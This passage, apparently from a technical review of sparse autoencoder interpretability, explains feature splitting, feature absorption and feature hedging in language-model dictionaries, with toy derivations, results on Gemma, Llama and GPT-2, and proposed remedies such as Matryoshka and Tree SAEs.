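Dorrell also derives when an extra latent stops helping. If the penalty is 2λ times the sum of the latent values, an ideal dictionary is wide enough once no reconstruction is off by more than λ. For the GPT-2 Small dictionary, which has 24,576 latents, λ was about 2.3, while the reconstruction error had a standard deviation of about 3 in its largest directions alone. By this standard, further splitting would still help.

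Actual autoencoders won't reach this limit, because the flat boundary of a ReLU latent usually can't isolate one ray from its neighbours. But penalising the number of active latents instead of their values wouldn't remove the incentive to split, since one active latent still incurs a smaller penalty than two.

### Giraffes and fat giraffes

Suppose a model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as "size", "furriness" and "tail length", and the next thirty layers use only those numbers to draw the animal. These later layers have no variable for "giraffe", and given suitable values they would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none.

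A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each animal is a characteristic mixture of the fifty numbers. If all fifty numbers were 1 and their directions were perpendicular, the activations of fifty separate latents would add up to 50, while a single latent for the mixture would need an activation of only √50, or about 7.1. A wider dictionary might also have a latent for "fat giraffe", which has a different size and so lies on a different ray. These latents would be easy to interpret and would predict the drawing well, but, like a successful probe, they needn't match variables that the model uses.

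The comparison with a language model is limited because the drawing model performs the same task on every input, so its fifty variables are always in use. A language model performs many tasks but only a few at a time, so a variable such as "furriness" would be off on most text. A dictionary also has to cover all the other tasks. If it has no room for a latent for each of a thousand animals, fifty latents that fire together may be the best solution available. The danger is therefore greatest for wide dictionaries and common subjects, where narrow latents reduce the loss on many tokens.

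### A method that does not split

If the number of parts depends on the objective, changing the objective should change the number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) compares two approaches on a language model with 67 million parameters. The first uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The second divides the model's weights into simple pieces. Only a few pieces should be necessary on any input, and switching off any combination of the others must leave the model's output almost unchanged.

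This last requirement discourages splitting. If the method divided one useful piece into ten narrow versions and marked nine as unnecessary on a given input, some of those nine could still be left on, which would make the output too large.

When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the size of a transcoder's dictionary eightfold, the number of active latents grew roughly in proportion, from about 4,000 to 32,000. The number of active weight pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 over an eightfold increase in capacity. They also measured how many latents in the small dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with more than one latent in the large dictionary. For one type of transcoder, 57.0% did, compared with 2.7% of the weight pieces.

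This suggests that much of the growth comes from the transcoders' objective. But Bricken and colleagues' conjecture also predicts groups of similar directions, so the matches can't show that the narrow latents are artefacts. The steady number of weight pieces doesn't prove that the method found the right ones either. The pieces' output directions had an average best-match similarity of 0.48 between runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way.

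### What would show that a split is real

A split is real if the model uses the parts differently in a way that a broad feature plus some reusable ones can't explain. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) holds that a causal claim requires changing a latent and measuring the effect on the model. For base64, researchers could add the difference between the digit and letter directions to the model's activations on tokens outside base64. If this made the model predict fewer digits there too, the difference would look like a general digit feature. If later layers responded to it only inside base64, the case for separate features would be stronger.

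The experiment needs a model with several layers. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, the latents feed almost directly into the output, where their effects add up, so treating (4, 3) as one feature or as the sum of two leads to the same prediction. In a deeper model, later layers can respond to a combination in ways they don't respond to either part alone.

Removing one latent at a time could be misleading. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that other latents may carry the same information, so a small effect doesn't mean the latent's direction is unimportant. Adding activity along the direction avoids this problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend comparing the result with equally large changes in other directions, and keeping the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that losing it doesn't distort the measurement.

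Bricken and colleagues' comparison of output weights nearly meets this standard, but it doesn't show that the model treats the three kinds of base64 as separate features. For the order of names in GPT-2 Small, the causal evidence favours one variable over ten.

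## Feature absorption, in which a latent goes silent on part of its concept

In feature absorption, a broad latent looks intact but doesn't fire on some examples of its concept where a more specific latent fires. This is harder to notice than a broad latent splitting into narrow ones, because then the broad latent disappears. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may fire on "silver" and "sun" but not on "short", because the latent for "short" also supplies the S direction. Dorrell's condition already rules out a clean pair of such latents in an optimal dictionary. A small example shows how the gap can develop gradually while the loss keeps falling.

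### How a narrow latent takes over a broad one

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect and derived it for two features. The parent feature, "begins with S", has direction f₁, and the child feature, "short", has direction f₂. The two directions are at right angles and have length 1. Each feature has a value of 1 when it is on, and the child is on only when the parent is. The activation is therefore f₁ + f₂ with probability p₁₁, f₁ with probability p₁₀, and otherwise 0.

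Suppose the child latent's decoder column takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, with δ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When the parent feature is on alone, the parent latent has a value of 1 and the child latent is silent, so the output is f₁. When both features are on, the parent latent's value is (f₁ − δf₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1. The output is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the latent values add up to only 2 − δ when both features are on. With λ = 1, the expected L1 penalty is

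p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises. Part of this fall is an accident of scale, because the child's decoder column has grown to a length of √(1 + δ²). With every column held at length 1, the child latent's value is √(1 + δ²) and the penalty is p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. This also falls as δ rises, though by less. The table uses p₁₁ = 0.02 and p₁₀ = 0.08, which makes "short" far more common than it really is.

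| Share δ | Parent latent when both features are on | Penalty, columns of any length | Penalty, columns of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.108 |

At δ = 1, the parent latent does not fire on a fifth of the examples of its concept, so its recall drops to 0.8, while its precision stays at 1.

Chanin and colleagues compare only the dictionaries in this one family, so their derivation doesn't show that full absorption is the best of all possible dictionaries, or that training will find it. For these three activations, though, we can show that no other exact reconstruction has a lower penalty if the decoder has columns of length 1 and no offset. Under those conditions, the latent values can't add up to less than the length of the reconstruction, and full absorption reaches that minimum on every token (1 for f₁ and √2 for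 f₁ + f₂). We can't conclude the same about a real dictionary, where other features are on at the same time and there are too few latents for every combination.

As with splitting, penalising the number of active latents instead of their values doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, but a takeover then helps only if it is complete. In a TopK autoencoder, a complete takeover leaves room for another latent to improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 12 artificial features.

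They also tested the derivation by training an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, each latent matched one feature perfectly. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent developed the predicted gap, while the latents for the two independent features stayed correct.

Some papers use "absorption" in a nearly opposite sense. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use it for a single "fruit" latent that replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. In their model, k child concepts are active at once, and each adds the shared direction plus its own part of length α. If each active latent adds a penalty of λ, the total loss is λ plus an error of α²k with one parent latent, and λk with separate child latents. The parent latent gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k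 − 1). When only one child is active, as in "short", the parent latent never gives a lower loss, so this threshold doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues describe.

### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength, but a decoder column contains a fixed mixture of directions. Chanin and colleagues studied the effect of this by letting the parent feature's value vary around 1. When both features were at 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at only 0.22. This is consistent with the child latent supplying about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent latent adding the missing 0.22. When the parent feature was at 0.90, the parent latent fell to 0.12, and when the feature was at 0.75, the latent was silent.

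Absorption is also partial if the child sometimes occurs alone. In another test, where 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were on. If the child latent had taken over more of the parent's direction, it would have added too much of that direction to tokens where the parent was off. But a strong enough sparsity penalty can outweigh this error. In a similar toy model, a fourfold increase in the L1 weight silenced the parent latent whenever both features were on.

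### The latent that misses "short"

To find such gaps in a language model, researchers need a concept whose instances they can list. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token. Their prompts contain examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and end with a new word whose first letter the model must give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's activations at that word. In every Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

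No dictionary's latents matched the probes' average F1. Latents from dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision but poor recall, while those from dictionaries with a high L0 tended to have high recall but poor precision. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though the best L0 varied by letter.

One dictionary for layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that detects words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of them but doesn't fire on "short". Another latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

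To check whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time, adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error back. They measured the change in the model's raw score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the S component from the "short" latent's direction and repeated the test with what was left, they found no significant effect, so the S component was responsible for the drop.

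### Why the best examples hide the gaps

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. For the main S latent, these would all contain words beginning with S. They are evidence that the latent is precise, but they can't reveal the words it misses, because they include only places where it fired. The strongest examples for the "short" latent would all be forms of "short", and nothing in them would suggest that the latent also carries spelling information. Partial absorption is no easier to spot, because the affected words are at the bottom of the ranking.

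To find the gap, researchers have to search through examples of the concept, including those on which the latent is silent. A small gap is easy to miss. If an S latent was silent on 2% of S words, someone who checked 50 random S words would miss the gap more than a third of the time. For a concept such as deception, researchers may have no reliable list of examples to check.

Intervening on a latent can reveal gaps in what it covers. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on another letter's latent. This often worked with the best dictionaries, but the answer changed completely for some words and hardly at all for others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, since switching off a latent that is already silent has no effect.

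### Measuring the absorption rate

A silent latent is not enough to establish absorption. For example, one dictionary has separate latents for words beginning with capital L and lowercase l. Either one misses many words, but together they cover the letter, which is ordinary feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues therefore measure absorption in four steps:

1. They find the main latents for a letter with a k-sparse probe, adding another latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
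2. They collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For up to 200 of these words per letter, they estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. They count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

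The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 90 of those pass the last test, then the rate is 9%. The metric doesn't attribute the other 60 misses to absorption.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary Chanin and colleagues tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones (those with lower L0). It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

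Two later papers suggest how much L0 matters. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 40. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, report 0.19 for one with an L0 of 100. Both dictionaries have 65,536 latents and use text from the same collection and activations from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their training may differ in other ways, but the lower rate at higher L0 agrees with the Gemma Scope results. Jin and colleagues also found that rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 0.1, so absorption isn't mainly a problem of rare concepts.

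These rates depend on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by inspecting examples. They believe a range of values would work equally well, such as a lead of anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0 in the last step. The metric misses absorption when the main latent still fires weakly, as in the toy models, and when several latents share the parent's direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore think their rates are probably too low.

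The original metric works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, attention copies the letter from the word's position to the position where the model will answer. Removing a latent at the word's position then has no effect, even if absorption continues. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version without this limit, which measures how much of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from the absorbing latent, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that component.

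Spelling may also be an unusually severe case. Every word in the test has exactly one first letter, so each letter has many words that fall entirely within its category, and frequent words are likely to have their own latents. Absorption also occurs outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words in a dictionary of 300 latents. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on the names "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. But we can't tell from a few examples how common such gaps are for other concepts.

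### Matryoshka dictionaries

Absorption lowers the loss, so most remedies change the loss or restrict the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues train nested dictionaries, named after Matryoshka dolls. The largest has 65,536 latents, and the four smaller ones consist of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and training minimises the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

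To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the parent latent belongs to a small dictionary and the child latent only to a larger one. When both features are on and the parent latent fires at 1, the small dictionary misses only f₂, so its squared error is 1. If the child has absorbed the parent, the small dictionary outputs zero and its squared error is 2. The larger dictionary is exact in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the total error, while with columns of length 1 it lowers the L1 penalty by only (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ. It now lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

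A slight takeover can still lower the total loss under an L1 penalty, because it adds δ² to the small dictionary's error but reduces the penalty by roughly δλ, which is larger when δ is small. The parent latent then fires a little too weakly but isn't silent. The nested losses also don't prevent absorption when parent and child enter at the same stage, because each dictionary then contains either both latents or neither.

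On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, nesting reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average number of latents needed per letter fell from three to one. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily". However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cautions that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every run.

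### Tied weights

Full absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. The parent latent reads along f₁ − f₂, so it is silent when the child is on, but it writes along f₁. Tying the weights prevents this by making each latent read and write along the same direction. In toy models like those above, tied autoencoders recovered every feature, even with ten features in nine dimensions, although the overlap between features in that case left some reconstruction error. These tests didn't extend to language models.

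Tying the weights doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder learns the correct latents. Latents along (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 can also reconstruct all the activations exactly with tied weights. Both fire at about 0.71 when the parent is on alone, and only the second fires, at about 1.41, when both features are on. With p₁₁ = 0.02 and p₁₀ = 0.08, the expected penalty is 0.141, higher than the correct pair's 0.120. But the wrong pair would have the lower penalty if the child were on in more than about 41% of the parent's occurrences. Tied weights should therefore work best for a common parent with a rare child, as in the toy models, where the child accompanied the parent a fifth of the time.

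### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. The method assigns parents to the narrower latents and sets a child latent to zero whenever its parent is silent. If the parent latent went silent on "short", the "short" latent would have to go silent too, and the reconstruction would lose both features. This rule still allows a parent to fire very weakly, so the method also requires each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation.

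Because the right tree isn't known in advance, the method reassigns child latents that have stopped firing, giving more of them to parents that are active on many tokens or on tokens that are reconstructed poorly. On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka dictionaries, and reconstruction was better. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. But the rigid structure leaves more latents permanently silent than other designs.

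### Consistency across samples

The usual sparsity penalty is computed separately for each token. C²R (cross-sample consistency regularization) is instead computed from pairs of latents over a whole batch. For each latent, Jin and colleagues find the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. They take the norm of each latent's values over the batch (the square root of the sum of their squares), add the two norms, and multiply the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions.

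In a batch of 100 tokens with the probabilities used above, 8 tokens have the parent alone and 2 have both features. The norms are then as follows:

| Dictionary | Parent latent's norm | Child latent's norm | Sum of norms | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pair | √10 | √2 | 4.58 | 12 |
| Full absorption | √8 | √4 | 4.83 | 10.83 |

The L1 penalty is lower for the absorbed pair, while the sum of norms is lower for the clean pair. The cosine factor widens the difference. It is 0 for the clean pair, whose directions are at right angles, and 0.5 for the absorbed pair.

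Jin and colleagues describe the argument about norms as a theoretical guarantee, but the sum of norms rises with δ only when δ is above 1/(1 + √(A/B)). A is the sum of the parent's squared values on tokens without the child, and B is the sum of the child's squared values. In the example, A = 8 and B = 2, so the norms favour more absorption until δ reaches 1/3. In the dictionaries they tested, the median ratio of A to B was about 82, which gives a threshold of only 0.1, and 88.1% of the absorption pairs met the condition. The cosine factor helps with small values of δ, since it falls to zero as the two directions approach a right angle.

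The table gives absorption rates for dictionaries with an L0 of 100. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | Qwen3 8B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

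Jin and colleagues call C²R the best method for absorption on Gemma, but in their results Matryoshka has lower absorption on both Gemma and Llama. The Gemma results are averages over five runs, and the confidence intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap. On Qwen, even the ordinary dictionary has an absorption rate below 0.01, which leaves little to improve. C²R's advantage over Matryoshka is that it better preserves the model's predictions, scoring 0.963 against 0.960 on Gemma. A stronger C²R penalty lowers absorption further but makes the predictions worse.

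### Whether the model uses the restored hierarchy

A method that favours broad latents tends to produce them whether or not the model has matching features. In the base64 example from the previous section, letters produce the activation (4, 3) and digits produce (4, −3). Suppose the smallest of the nested dictionaries has room for only one base64 latent, and letters and digits are equally common. The best direction is then (1, 0), which represents base64 in general. A Matryoshka dictionary would learn this latent even if the model had only the two narrow features, so we can't infer from the latent which features the model has.

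Nested firing is also weak evidence. Cao and colleagues took a latent that fires on time words, such as "today" and "morning", and looked for latents that fired only when it did. One of these apparent children fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent happened to fire weakly on those words. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on about 20% of all tokens, so it looked like the parent of many unrelated latents. In a Tree SAE, children fire only with their assigned parents by design, so nested firing there isn't a discovery. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's and child's decoder directions to match a probe for the child's concept. This filters out accidental pairs, but it tests only what the activations contain and doesn't show how the model uses them.

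Experiments that change the activations can also be inconclusive. In the *HiPACE* experiments, Zhang and colleagues added the parent direction of a word family to activations in Pythia-160M. This raised the model's score for the parent category, and reversing the direction lowered it. But adding a child's direction had the same median effect. The model evidently responds to something the family shares, but the experiment doesn't show that it has a separate parent feature.

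The evidence is better for spelling. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent, the model lost its preference for S only if the removal included the latent's S component. The model was therefore using the S direction on a word where the S latent was silent, which is a good reason to treat the silence as the autoencoder's mistake. The prompts asked for the first letter, so the model might not use that direction in ordinary text. Researchers could test any parent latent from a Matryoshka dictionary or Tree SAE in the same way, by removing only the parent's direction on the child's tokens and checking whether the model loses the ability that the parent is supposed to provide.

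## Feature hedging, in which several concepts share one latent

Absorption requires a dictionary with latents for both a broad feature and a narrow one. If there is room for only one of them, the latent points mainly along one feature and partly along another that tends to occur with it, because mixing the two lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this error in *Feature Hedging* and argued that it is normal in language-model dictionaries, which almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features.

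### One latent for two features

We can reuse the two perpendicular features from the previous section. "Begins with S" (f₁) is on alone with probability 0.08 and together with "short" (f₂) with probability 0.02. This time the dictionary has a single latent, which reads and writes along one direction of length 1, tilted from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ. With no offset or penalty, the expected squared error is

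0.12 − 0.08 cos²θ − 0.02 (cos θ + sin θ)²

This is smallest when tan 2θ = 2 × 0.02/0.08 = 0.5, which gives a tilt of about 13°.

| Tilt | Error when f₁ is on alone | Error when both are on | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| 13.3° | 0.053 | 0.553 | 0.0153 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0400 |

A small tilt of ε radians adds about ε² to the error when f₁ is on alone, but removes about 2ε when both features are on. Some tilt therefore lowers the average error, no matter how rare "short" is.

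The tilted latent still fires on every S word and on nothing else, so its precision and recall are perfect. But its direction contains about a quarter as much of "short" as of "begins with S". Adding this direction to the model's activations to make the model write S words would therefore also push the model towards "short".

### Why correlation matters

A real autoencoder also has a decoder offset, which can supply the average amount of a feature that has no latent. Suppose the latent has a value of 1 whenever f₁ is on and 0 otherwise. The best offset then contains f₂ in the amount P(f₂ on, given f₁ off), and the best direction for the latent contains f₂ in the amount P(f₂ on, given f₁ on) minus P(f₂ on, given f₁ off). If the features are independent, this difference is zero, so the latent's direction does not tilt toward f₂.

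Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent autoencoders on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, with f₁ on in a quarter of the samples. The results have the signs that this argument predicts:

| Relation between features | P(f₂ on), f₁ on | P(f₂ on), f₁ off | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ only |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
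| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

A stronger L1 penalty helped only with the positive correlation. There, a latent that contains some of f₂ also fires when f₂ is on alone, and the penalty discourages these extra firings. In the other two correlated cases, the tilt causes no extra firings. Adding a second latent worked better for plain correlation, since two latents recovered both features exactly. This agrees with Dorrell's condition for optimal dictionaries, under which correlated features can keep separate latents if they are sometimes off together. But when f₂ occurs only with f₁, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

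*Broken Latents*, an earlier post by the group that named absorption, found the problem in slightly larger toy models. An autoencoder with five latents and tied weights, trained on 20 independent features, recovered exactly the five that contributed most to the squared error. The researchers then made two of those five occur only when a sixth feature, which had no latent, also occurred. Both latents took in some of the sixth feature, and each also took in a negative amount of the other. The negative parts probably prevent the reconstruction from including the sixth feature twice when both latents fire. Tied weights had eliminated absorption in toy models, but they didn't prevent this mixing.

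The post also describes a warning sign of a mixed latent. Its values had four peaks, depending on which features were on, while the values of a clean latent clustered around one. The researchers added a penalty on weak firings, which restored clean latents in several of the toy models. In one toy model, though, the most important feature lost its latent. They couldn't get the method to work well on language models, perhaps because the peaks there overlap.

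### How hedging differs from absorption

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Features affected | A parent and child that both have latents | Correlated features, at least one without a latent |
| Parent latent's encoder | Contains the child negatively | Contains the child positively |
| Parent latent's decoder | Unchanged | Contains the child |
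| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |

The small nested dictionaries in a Matryoshka dictionary make absorption less likely, but they have so few latents that hedging becomes more likely. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. When the children's frequencies differed, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left slight hedging for the most common child and slight absorption for the rarest.

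Researchers trained five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved results on sparse probing and on one test of whether concepts have separate latents. On a closely related test, higher weights on the small dictionaries worked better, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

### Evidence from language models

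If hedging occurs, an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, and giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues tested this in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing training. They also continued training the original dictionary on the same text, so that extra training alone couldn't explain a difference. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within a space spanned by 64 random directions.

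In Gemma 2 2B, the result was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher at widths of 4,096 or less. In a separate trial, the researchers added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS files (style sheets) in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links.

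These results fit hedging, but splitting could produce them too. In the base64 example, one latent for both letters and digits would point along (1, 0). If a new latent pointing along (0.8, −0.6) took over the digits, the old one would move to (0.8, 0.6), away from the new direction. The measure would count that movement as hedging even if the old latent had matched a general base64 feature in the model.

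A benchmark with known features avoids this ambiguity. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with realistic frequencies, correlations and hierarchies, and about 34 features active at a time. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents and compared each latent with the feature whose direction it matched best. The best design, a Matryoshka dictionary, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. When they made the correlations stronger, explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly. Every feature in the benchmark is a direction by construction, and most are easy to read with a linear probe, so a dictionary can mix features that are separable in the activations.

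### Too few active latents

Mixing can also occur in a dictionary with a latent for every feature, if too few latents can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, each on in 40% of samples, so that two were on at a time on average. The fifth feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. But when they started a dictionary at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the first four features took in some of the fifth. When they made the correlations negative, these latents took in a negative amount of the fifth feature, and with no correlation they took in none.

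Negative mixing could affect many latents, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering with latents is often disappointing.

In a larger toy model, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the loss favoured wrong latents. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse.

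Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some activations contain more features than the number of latents allowed to fire. The proof relies on the same trade-off that produced the 13° tilt. Suppose features i and j are both on, but only latent i may fire. Tilting latent i slightly towards j reduces the error on these activations in proportion to the tilt and raises it elsewhere only in proportion to the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt lowers the total error. But the proof leaves out offsets, so it always predicts a positive tilt, even for negatively correlated features, where the experiments found a negative one. The offset probably accounts for the difference, as it did with a single latent.

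### Too many active latents

An L0 above the true value causes another problem. BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty, so when there are spare firings, training doesn't penalize using two latents where one would do. If two latents may always fire, the wrong pair from the previous section, (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, is as good as the correct one.

The loss doesn't favour the wrong pair, however, and the toy results reflect this. With an L0 of 18 instead of 11, many latents were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training let the dictionary recover every feature, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. When the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start too high and lower it.

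There may be no single L0 that is right for every latent in a dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU dictionaries did better than BatchTopK ones in probing tests at high L0, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own cut-off, while a trained BatchTopK dictionary has one cut-off for all its latents. The best L0 also depends on width. For a dictionary with only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, it was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were active at once on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the 25 features that had been left out.

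### A diagnostic for L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that needs no labels, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents each contain some of the same extra feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if two latents are otherwise perpendicular but each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the extra feature, their cosine similarity with each other is 0.09. In the toy model with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0.

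They then trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes on the latents did best at roughly the same L0. Most of the public dictionaries they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which is too sparse by this standard.

The evidence for a particular L0 is weaker. In one Gemma layer the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out values that are too low. Some of the probes could use 16 latents, so they could succeed even if no single latent was clean. In the absorption experiments on the same model, individual latents detected first letters best at an L0 of only 25–100. The best L0 may therefore depend on the concept and on whether researchers want to use one latent or several.

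The diagnostic also assumes that the model's own features are nearly perpendicular. If the model stores related features along similar directions, an accurate dictionary will have similar directions too, and a less accurate dictionary may have the lowest average.

### Models that share directions on purpose

In the original toy models of superposition, overlap was mostly harmful, and correlated features tended to get perpendicular directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap between correlated features can be useful. They trained the same kind of network on text from Wikipedia. Each sample listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress the list and then reconstruct it.

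The network's readout for a word adds up three things: a contribution from the word itself, contributions from overlapping words that are also present, and an offset. Suppose that "Christmas" contributes 1 to its own readout, that "December" and other seasonal words contribute 0.8 in total, and that the offset is −0.8:

- "Christmas" without the seasonal words gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
- "Christmas" with them gives 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.
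- The seasonal words without "Christmas" give 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

The numbers are illustrative, but the trained network behaved this way. Its readout for "Christmas" was about 0.2 when the word appeared alone, and the other words in the passage improved the readout in 81% of the test samples containing "Christmas". The readout for "Beatles" depended even more on context. It explained over half of the word's variance in real passages, but almost none when the word appeared alone.

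This arrangement saves capacity when certain words tend to appear together. It was most prominent in narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language model training. Related words formed clusters, and the months formed a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer trained to recall which words had appeared so far. As they gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the directions for the months became perpendicular to one another, while those for the rarer Roman numerals stayed in order.

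A network can keep concepts distinct even when their directions overlap. No month's direction was perpendicular to the others, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an explained variance of 0.98. A dictionary that gave several months one latent would therefore discard information. Other words had an explained variance below 0.3 but still lay in the right cluster. The network had apparently stored what they shared with related words and little else. For those words, a merged latent would accurately describe the network, and a wider dictionary couldn't supply the missing distinction.

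### Telling a hedged latent from a shared feature

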